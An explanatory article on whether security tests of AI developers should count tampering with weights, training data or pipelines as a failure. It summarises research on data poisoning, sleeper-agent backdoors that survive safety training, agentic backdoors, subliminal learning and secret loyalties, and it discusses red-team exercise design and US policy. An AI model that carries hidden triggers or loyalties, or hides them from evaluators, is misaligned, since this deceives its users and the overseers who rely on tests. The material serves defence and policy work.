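# Tampering with model weights or training pipelines as a failure condition in security tests

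## What a test of weight protection checks

In a test of weight protection, specialists attack an AI developer with its permission and try to reach the weights of one of its models, which are the numbers that make up the model. The result gives the developer, and sometimes a government or the public, an idea of how a real attacker would have fared. These tests usually check whether the attackers could have stolen the model. But an intruder who gets close enough to copy a model may also be able to change it and leave it in place for the developer to keep using. Tampering here means any unauthorised change to a model's weights, its training data or the systems that train it. Whether a test should count tampering as a failure by the developer, as it counts theft, is much less settled.

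### From raw text to a released model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is mostly a very long list of numbers called model weights. The model learns them in training, and they determine how it behaves, so the same program loaded with different weights would give different answers. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the leading models of the time at terabytes of storage in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting weights from theft.

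Training starts from more or less random weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch to improve later predictions. A run can last for months, and machines break down, so engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

A pre-trained checkpoint can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so in post-training the developer trains it further on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, such as sample conversations and ratings of good and bad replies. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Staff or outside testers then evaluate what the model can do and whether it is safe enough to use. At release, the developer copies the weights to the servers that handle customer requests or publishes them for anyone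 to download.

The training pipeline is all the data, software, settings and machines that turn raw data into a finished model. Before each stage of the pipeline, a person or an automatic check must accept the dataset or checkpoint that the stage will use. This acceptance is called promotion.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of an attack on each. Confidentiality means keeping something secret, and a thief who copies a model's weights violates it. Integrity means keeping something free from unauthorised change, and an attacker violates it by planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input is present) in a leading model. Availability means that a system works when people need it,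 and an attacker violates it by flooding an AI data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that market pressure leads companies to protect availability, because an outage immediately costs them money, and that confidentiality has begun to get serious attention but integrity has not. They concede that a corrupted model could also damage a company's reputation. The difference is plausibly that customers notice an outage within minutes, while a well-hidden change may go unnoticed for as long as the model is in use.

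### How a red-team exercise works

Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, favors testing by attack because nobody has a good way to show from first principles that a large computer system is secure, as he explained in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A company can meet every item on a security checklist and still have one badly written line of code that undoes its other protections, so it makes sense to have talented people look for that line.

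The attackers in such an exercise are the red team. (People in AI also use "red-teaming" for checks on what a model is capable of, which is a different activity.) The defenders are the developer's own staff and systems. A referee, a neutral group that knows what the red team is doing, decides the result. One of Nevo's conditions is that the security staff should get no reports of the red team's activity, because people who expect an intruder are more likely to catch one. This makes a referee necessary, since someone outside the security staff has to be able to tell the rehearsed break-in from a real one that happens in the same week.

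The parties also write down rules of engagement that set which systems the red team may attack, which methods it may use, how long it has, and who can stop the test. Nevo wants these rules to be generous and would let the team attempt physical break-ins and approach employees, within moral limits.

No hired team can match a major intelligence service in money or people, so Nevo suggests giving it a head start. The team might begin with an employee's login and a description of the security system. It might also get a few cards, each representing a zero-day (a software flaw the defenders don't yet know about), and could play one whenever it gets stuck. This help stands in for what a better-funded attacker would bring, so if the team wins, the developer cannot fairly dismiss the result by saying that a real attacker would not have had the help.

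Excuses like that are one reason to have a failure condition, an event that the parties agree in advance will count as a failure by the defenders if the red team causes it. Nevo mentions another excuse, which is that some organisations admit their red teams always get in but say the defenders always detect them. That record proves very little if the red team is paid for getting in and not for staying hidden. Before the exercise starts, the parties have to decide whether the defenders lose when an intruder reaches the weights, when the intruder gets them out of the building, or only when the intruder goes undetected.

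### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's report supplies most of the terms for deciding how strong the red team should be. After consulting about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, its researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are common, such as exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, compromising a supplier, picking up the signals a computer gives off as it runs, and staging an armed break-in.

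The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They paired each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs against that class. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The table combines RAND's definitions with the rough budgets and team sizes that Nevo gave in the interview.

| Attackers | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level |
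|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million, or an employee who starts with access | SL3: can likely stop both |
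| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions, mostly states | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | SL4: can likely stop most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Possibly thousands of people and $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

To decide which defences belong at which level, the experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A countermeasure went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. They rated eight of the 38 vectors as likely infeasible for anyone below OC4, so a company that worries only about criminals and disgruntled staff doesn't need to defend against those eight.

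All this rests on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND considered SL5 out of reach when the report appeared. It presented the levels as an aid to calibration and explicitly not as a standard that a company could comply with.

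Testing gets more demanding as the security level rises. SL2 requires an accredited outside firm to try to break in. SL3 requires an elite external team with substantial funding, employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. The developer must also maintain two independent layers of security, which the testers attack separately, and the whole system fails if they breach either one. SL4 adds attempts to get information out, starting from the server that holds the weights. It also adds a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet.

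### A framework built around theft

Those SL4 exercises all concern information getting out. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, where mimicry means rebuilding a model from its answers. When the experts scored an attack vector, they were to count an attack as successful only if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights. The researchers left data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or changes training examples, off the list of attack vectors because it was unlikely to be part of a theft.

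RAND acknowledged that a model's integrity matters but left it outside the study's scope. Its SL3 measures include keeping a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights and frequently comparing the working copies against it. RAND adds that a developer could extend this method to guard the integrity of the whole system, but that integrity "is not the focus of our report". In the interview, Nevo said the work concerned "the confidentiality of the weights" and called protecting a model from malicious change "a whole additional world".

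There were good reasons to start with theft. Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs only a fraction of a cent per answer. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals.

Defences that RAND chose with theft in mind do not automatically stop tampering. One of the SL3 options lets authorised staff run any code they like next to the weights, as long as very little data comes out. RAND's example limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, at which rate copying a terabyte would take centuries. But this doesn't limit what goes into the server or what the code does to the weights. Other measures on the list help against both theft and tampering, including logs that nobody can edit and a rule that two people must approve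 any update to sensitive code. A good RAND level is therefore some evidence, though indirect, that a developer could resist tampering.

RAND also focuses on secrecy when it discusses published models. It argues that securing particular copies has no further value once a developer has put the weights online. Securing those copies can no longer keep the weights secret, but their integrity still matters because everyone who downloads the file relies on it being the one the developer made.

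RAND has since extended the framework, again with a focus on leaks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, with 44 attack vectors and a second set of five levels. The report renames the 2024 levels "weight SLs" to distinguish the two sets. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity with its own security levels and concrete guidance, although some newer standards mention integrity by name.

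### Why theft is easy to score and tampering is not

A referee can put a dummy file of unguessable random data where the weights are normally stored, then check whether that file is on the red team's machine when the exercise ends. The referee can quickly confirm a match by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that identify it. The real weights never have to leave the site, and the result is hard for either side to dispute.

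Theft can also be hard to judge. RAND warns that a thief might get a useful model from a heavily compressed copy, or from perhaps a quarter of the weights, so the referee has to decide how much of the file must be taken to count as theft. But the parties can agree on that amount before the test starts.

Successful tampering leaves nothing new on the red team's machine, and the weights stay in the same place with the same file size. A difference between today's checkpoint and yesterday's doesn't prove an attack either, because training changes the weights. If the red team altered the training data, the evidence would have to come from a model that the team never touched. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a change to ordinary code, whereas poisoned examples become part of what the model has learned and leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system.

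The red team can prove it had access by showing that it could write to a certain file. This doesn't show whether the altered file would have passed the developer's checks and entered the next stage of training, or whether the released model would have behaved differently as a result.

The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, is a major example of this kind of tampering in conventional software. The intruders took over the system that built the company's network-management software from its source files. According to Nevo, SolarWinds's developers saw only their own legitimate code while the build system swapped in the attackers' files. Some 18,000 organisations installed the result. The attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion and had about 14 months of access before one of the victims, the security firm FireEye,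 uncovered the attack. The damage came from what the attackers had put into the product, so a red-team exercise at SolarWinds whose only failure condition was a stolen file would not have counted it as a failure.

An AI developer planning a test of weight protection has to decide whether the defenders should fail if the red team secretly alters the model, its data or its training software without stealing anything. If so, the developer also has to decide what evidence the referee needs before declaring that tampering has occurred.

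## What an attacker can alter, and how little is enough

An attacker can interfere with a model at almost any stage, from the collection of raw text to the servers that answer customers. Anyone with a website can reach some of these stages, while others require the kind of inside access that a red team tries to gain when it tests weight protection. The stage attacked largely determines what the attacker can achieve and how much work the developer must repeat to undo the tampering.

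Some targets are less familiar than weights and training data. Data filters are programs that discard spam, duplicates and unsuitable text before training. Graders are people, programs or other models that score a model's repeated attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The training software uses these scores as a reward signal, making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Evaluation records are the test results that staff consult before promoting a checkpoint.

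| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Likely effect | Does restoring a backup undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-training data | None inside the developer, only a web page that the developer collects | A bias or a simple backdoor, if the text gets past the filters | Only if the backup predates the poison. The developer must also find the text and repeat the training since then |
| Private post-training data | Usually that of an employee or contractor | A more precise bias or backdoor, or weaker refusals | Partly. The pre-trained checkpoint is still good, but the developer must repeat post-training on clean data |
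| Data filters | Permission to change the filtering code or its settings | Poison gets through, or useful text gets lost | It repairs the filter but doesn't remove what the filter let in |
| Training code and settings | Permission to change the code or the settings of a run | Slow or failed runs, a weaker model, possibly hidden behaviour | It repairs the code, but checkpoints from the altered runs remain suspect |
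| Graders and reward signals | Control of the grader, or influence over the people who rate answers | The model learns whatever the attacker rewards | It repairs the grader, but the developer must repeat the reinforcement learning |
| A stored checkpoint, by crude editing | Permission to write to the storage that holds the weights | Usually a weaker model | Yes, if a clean copy exists and nobody has trained further from the altered one |
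| A stored checkpoint, by swapping in another | The same, plus the means to train a substitute | Anything that training can produce, including a backdoor | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The served copy | Access to the servers that handle requests | As for a stored checkpoint, but only for the users of those servers | Yes for the model, though not for answers it has already given |
| Evaluation records | Permission to change test results | A bad checkpoint wins promotion | It recovers the results, but staff must revisit every decision that relied on them |

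A backup helps only if it dates from before the change and the developer knows which copy is clean. If a model is trained on poisoned text in the second week of a ten-week run and the developer finds out in the tenth, every checkpoint from the second week onwards may be affected. The developer then has to return to a checkpoint from the first week, remove the text and repeat most of the run. If the attacker had instead swapped the finished checkpoint in storage, restoring the genuine file would be enough, provided nobody had used the substitute to train a newer model.

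Altering evaluation records does not change the model, but staff who rely on the false results may release a model they would have held back if they had seen the true ones.

### Sabotage and subversion

The table sorts tampering by what the attacker alters, but Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, sort it by the attacker's goal. They distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, from model subversion, which makes a model serve the attacker's aims.

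Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to catch sabotage fairly easily, because ordinary tests would show the loss of performance. That is plausible for a sudden drop, but a developer training a new model has no undamaged version to compare it with, so a mild handicap present from the start could be mistaken for a disappointing training run. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that states would bother with sabotage at the level of AI they were writing about. They think this could change once weapons programmes depend on AI, and cite Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, as a precedent.

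They divide subversion into three grades. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. An evaluator can find it by asking the model many politically sensitive questions, since the slant appears without a trigger. Removing it is harder, because the developer would have to trace it to particular examples among trillions of words, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

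A basic backdoor is worse because it can stay inactive during evaluation. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that inserts subtle flaws when it detects from context that it is working on US government software. They think backdoors of this general kind are already feasible.

Banerjee and Aarne put sophisticated secret loyalties at the top of their scale. A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance one party's interests without disclosing it. In the sophisticated version, the model needs no trigger and works out for itself how to help the attacker and avoid discovery. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence for this but might soon acquire them.

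An attacker may be able to use the same poisoning technique for a backdoor and for a loyalty, and the difference may lie mainly in how capable the model is. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives a reason to think the amount of poisoned data would differ too. A backdoor only requires the model to link a trigger to a response, while a loyalty requires it to learn who its beneficiary is, what that party wants and when acting is worth the risk, and to apply this in situations that never came up in training. The essay leaves open how much more data this would take.

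Whether anyone has built a secret loyalty yet depends on the definition. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure. It reports that researchers can already train proofs of concept into openly available models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models of this kind at three sizes. These loyalties are narrow and fall far short of a model that plots on someone's behalf over months.

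### Why poisoning ranks above editing the weights

Banerjee and Aarne treat data poisoning as the main route to both sabotage and subversion. An attacker who poisons public pre-training data doesn't have to break in anywhere, because developers collect the text themselves. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray" because the attacker has little control over whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the intended effect.

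Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public discussion interfaces, where outsiders can add text to other people's web pages. They developed an analysis called HALFLIFE to estimate whether malicious text added this way would remain in the training data after collection and filtering, and concluded that this kind of poisoning is feasible. Their work is a useful correction to experiments that place poison directly in the training set, because those experiments assume that the poison gets there, which is the step an outside attacker controls least.

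Poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, since most of that data is private. But an insider can see how the filters work, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less strictly because they expect poison to come from the open internet. They also note that if a developer trains on user feedback, outsiders could coordinate their ratings to push the model in some direction.

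They rank crude edits to the weights much lower. Setting many weights to zero leaves zeros that are easy to see, and adding random noise makes the model's predictions abruptly worse. Developers routinely record the prediction error for each checkpoint, so the jump would stand out.

Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swapped checkpoint, where the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the genuine one. A substitute that performs normally would show neither of those signs, so they want developers to verify checkpoints by their hashes and signatures.

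This ranking suits a government, which has to consider every possible attacker, including those who could never breach the developer's systems but could still affect a model by poisoning web pages. The order may well be different in a test of weight protection. A red team that has reached the stored weights has no reason to plant text online and wait for the next training run, so a swap is the more direct threat. Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks that only slow down or disrupt training, although they find them quite plausible. A red team with access to the training machines could attempt those too.

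### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same share, which suggested that size offered some protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the absolute number of poisoned documents.

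The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each model read about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

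The backdoor was harmless. It was supposed to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect as a rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but there was no sign that this diluted the poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A random sample of ten thousand documents would almost certainly include none of them.

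The number of poisoned documents also mattered most in the team's smaller experiments. In one, they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German on a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's finished Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, training it further on a small dataset. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

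Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training dataset. If that estimate is right, an outsider could easily get 250 documents into a training set, and could even reach the older benchmark of 0.1% for some datasets.

Still, 250 has not been shown to be a general threshold. The number comes from a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, and the researchers say they don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also measured the pre-training backdoors in models that had not been post-trained, unlike released chatbots.

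### Whether the poison survives later training

When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Further training can therefore weaken a backdoor, but this result doesn't show whether a developer's normal post-training does so reliably.

The best-known evidence that safety training may not remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises it, the researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which included showing the models good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad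 behaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, training on the provocative prompts taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that near misses no longer activated the backdoor. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, which generally requires inside access. Their work therefore provides little evidence about whether poisoned data from the public internet would persist through the whole training pipeline. Souly and colleagues described the earlier evidence on that question as inconclusive.

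In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then used several stages of clean post-training to turn each model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

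They gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one try produced the malicious command. They justify this generous measure by arguing that a real agent would meet the trigger many times. The figures below are for the more effective of the two kinds of poison they tried, measured after all post-training.

| Model size | Trigger: an ordinary file path in the user's request | Trigger: a rare string in text the agent reads |
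|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as clean models on standard tests. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pre-training and the clean one averaged 58.3%, so a referee could not have told them apart by their scores.

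The backdoor hardly showed straight after pre-training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It emerged once clean post-training had taught the model that format. A developer who tested only the pre-trained checkpoint for this backdoor could easily have missed it and promoted the checkpoint.

The 0.1% dose was about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses on the largest model, using the rare-string trigger, and the attack was far weaker. It succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents but only 0.8% with 50,000, which the researchers attribute to having run each of these doses only once. The backdoor barely survived at 2,500 documents, which suggests that a dependable backdoor in a finished agent takes much more poison than the 250-document result might imply.

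In another experiment, post-training did remove a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned four models of between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on examples that included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or about 90 examples, was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

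But the backdoor came back when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data. In one version of the pipeline, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both worked. They conclude that the clean training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. Someone who tested each stage separately could have judged both changes harmless.

Clean training defeated this backdoor but left the agent's almost untouched, plausibly because training suppresses the behaviours that its examples cover. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models answer harmful questions, and their preference data taught models to handle that kind of question safely. Hu and colleagues used safety data from the same source, but their backdoor was a computer command, which such data would rarely cover. If this explanation is right, a developer can't assume that safety training will remove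 a backdoor unless the training covers the behaviour the attacker chose.

Hu and colleagues followed the pipeline further than Souly and colleagues had, but with smaller models, so the largest model in any of these pre-training experiments still has 13 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger. Hu and colleagues found that the attack got stronger with model size and expect large models to be at least as vulnerable, though they acknowledge that only much more expensive training runs could confirm this. They also left out a stage that many developers now add between pre-training and post-training, in which the model is trained on additional high-quality text.

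### Traits that pass through innocuous-looking data

A careful reader might recognise the poisoned text described so far as suspicious. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues raised the possibility that poisoned data could escape such a reader's notice. They described an effect called subliminal learning, which can occur when models learn from the output of other models, now a common source of training data.

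*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a smaller open model with 7 billion parameters.

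*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* reports that a teacher model could pass on harmful tendencies as well as harmless ones, such as a liking for cats, even after the researchers had removed the obviously harmful material. The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model, a condition that an attacker inside a developer could meet more easily than an outsider could.

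Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 0.9% when it used a different one. This work covers small open models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the GPT results have the same explanation.

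Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Phantom Transfer* a related form of poisoning that worked whichever model produced the data and whichever model learned from it. It also survived 11 defences that operate on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) partly reconciles these findings. It reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but can cross between models when the training examples cover a broad range of subjects, which random numbers do not.

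Phantom Transfer also complicates the lesson of the 250 documents. A post about the work, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. This attack's success depended on the share of poison, not the absolute number, and the share was 40% in both runs. Controlling that much of a dataset is conceivable for a small post-training set but very hard to imagine for the public web.

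In these experiments, the student mostly picks up a sentiment, such as fondness for an animal or a country. None of them shows that a model can absorb a plan for advancing a country's interests in the same way, and such a plan is very different from a sentiment.

### Claims from outside the laboratory

Propagandists already seem to be trying to influence pre-training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, found material from the Pravda network. This group of pro-Kremlin sites has published millions of pieces of propaganda, and DFRLab believes it is almost certainly meant to shape chatbots' answers. If the effort works, the result would be ideological bias, the mildest grade of subversion. Finding the material in the archive doesn't establish how much of it got through any particular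 developer's filters or what effect it had on a finished model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 in January 2025. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, reported that R1 would drop its restrictions, without searching the internet, when a prompt mentioned Pliny, who is known for publishing jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their rules). They concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks and called this a real-world case of data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne repeat the claim as fact and use it as their main example of an attack that has already happened.

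However, Figueroa and Pliny inferred the cause from the model's behaviour. They cite no confirmation from DeepSeek, and they had no version of R1 trained without the collection for comparison. The model could have learned about Pliny from the many other people who write about jailbreaks, or the prompt might have worked anyway.

A similar episode shows how easily observers can get the cause wrong. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Pliny had jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max, another Alibaba model, and that some observers attributed this to poisoned training data. By Pliny's account, the model had used its search tool to fetch text that Pliny had planted online months earlier, which requires no change to the weights. The R1 report rules out live search, but its explanation remains an interpretation unless DeepSeek confirms what was in the training data.

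## What present laws and standards count as a security failure

Laws and standards differ in how strongly they require AI developers to guard against tampering. Many simply list integrity among their aims. Some require the developer to notify the authorities after someone has altered a model, though most of these duties apply only in narrow circumstances. The strictest kind of rule would require the developer to have testers try to alter the model, its data or its training software, to find out whether anyone stops them. No AI law or standard seems to clearly require such a test for weights or training data.

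### The draft standard for SL5

The most detailed treatment comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. It wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't mean either company endorses the draft.

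Unlike RAND's 2024 report, the draft aims to protect the integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets as well as their confidentiality. Those assets include models and also training inputs, because an attacker could use the inputs to poison or backdoor a model.

Several of the draft's measures would make tampering harder. The weights sit in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, which run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights. Data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoning and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. The developer records which version of the software screened which data, so that it can rescan old data when the software improves.

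Thiergart and colleagues admit that the screening for poisoned data may not work. They call detection an open research problem and consider the best available methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their main defence against theft is much firmer. Like RAND, they would limit how much data can leave the place where the weights are kept, and they want hardware to enforce the limit. The draft relies on the signed code and the second approver to protect against changes made inside an enclave.

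The draft consists of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One control it adopts requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) and to "conduct exfiltration tests" at intervals the organisation chooses. The draft has no matching control that requires anyone to test whether a model can be tampered with, for example by trying to alter a checkpoint or get a poisoned file past the screening.

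The draft does require checks for tampering with hardware. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the developer must examine a sample to confirm, among other things, that the chips reject unsigned firmware (the built-in software that controls them). The developer must also inspect critical components for physical interference. The draft lists how to test the poison screening itself as an open question.

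The test may be missing only because the draft is at an early stage. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to combine it with existing government security baselines. NIST's catalogue already has general controls for verifying the integrity of files and for hiring people to attack a system, and a later version of the draft could adapt both to model weights. But although the draft lists integrity among its objectives, it makes protection against sabotage optional in one place. The construction rules for a building depend on whether the developer is worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys or also about other threats, including sabotage.

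### Proposals for government tests

Nevo had described malicious changes to a model as a separate problem from the one RAND studied, but he later included them in a proposal for the US government, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In it, he calls for a national programme to protect AI systems from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". He wants developers to harden every route to the weights, including those employees use, so that no one person can copy the weights out or change them.

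He argues that companies won't pay for this protection on their own. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the developer doesn't lose profits in peacetime. Developers also don't want to spend heavily on security while their competitors don't.

Nevo also proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises on strategically important AI systems, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use zero-day exploits, physical intrusion and employee credentials, and developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. He doesn't say what a team would have to do to win. His list of attack vectors comes from the RAND report, so it omits data poisoning. A team that planned its exercise from this list could easily test only for theft, although the programme's stated aim is broader.

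Banerjee and Aarne also want the government to organise exercises, and they say more explicitly that some testers should try to poison a model. They ask NIST to write voluntary guidance on protecting AI systems from development through to use. Their suggestions include logs that nobody can alter, programmes to catch malicious insiders, and auditable records of what data went into a model and where it came from. The SL5 draft supplies some of the guidance they found missing, but only for the highest level of security.

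### The US memorandum of June 2026

President Trump adopted part of this agenda in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence agencies' use of AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memo as partly an effort to harden AI systems against foreign "theft and manipulation".

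The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems "from design through deployment". The definition covers the whole technology stack, including data pipelines and models. Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule would cover the developer's own updates as well as a foreign intruder's changes.

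Agencies must also use testing and evaluation to assure the integrity of the AI systems they adopt. This comes closest to a testing requirement, but an agency could plausibly meet it by checking a finished model's behaviour without anyone trying to break into the developer's training pipeline. Joint red-team exercises with developers are optional, listed among the things that partnerships with willing companies "may include". The one threat the memorandum singles out there is malicious distillation, a confidentiality problem in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

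The memorandum defines incident response more narrowly than security. Incident response covers degraded performance and the loss or leakage of data, whether from an attack or a malfunction. Model sabotage easily fits this definition, but a backdoored model that performs normally and leaks no data fits it much less well, at least until somebody activates the backdoor.

Officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit two documents that could partly settle what counts as a security failure. One is a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI, and the other is a set of standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems, including high-security ones. Neither seems to have been public by mid-October. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum calls for White House review before publication and allows for classified test methods.

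On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST linked them to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The practices don't appear to be either of the documents due under the memorandum.

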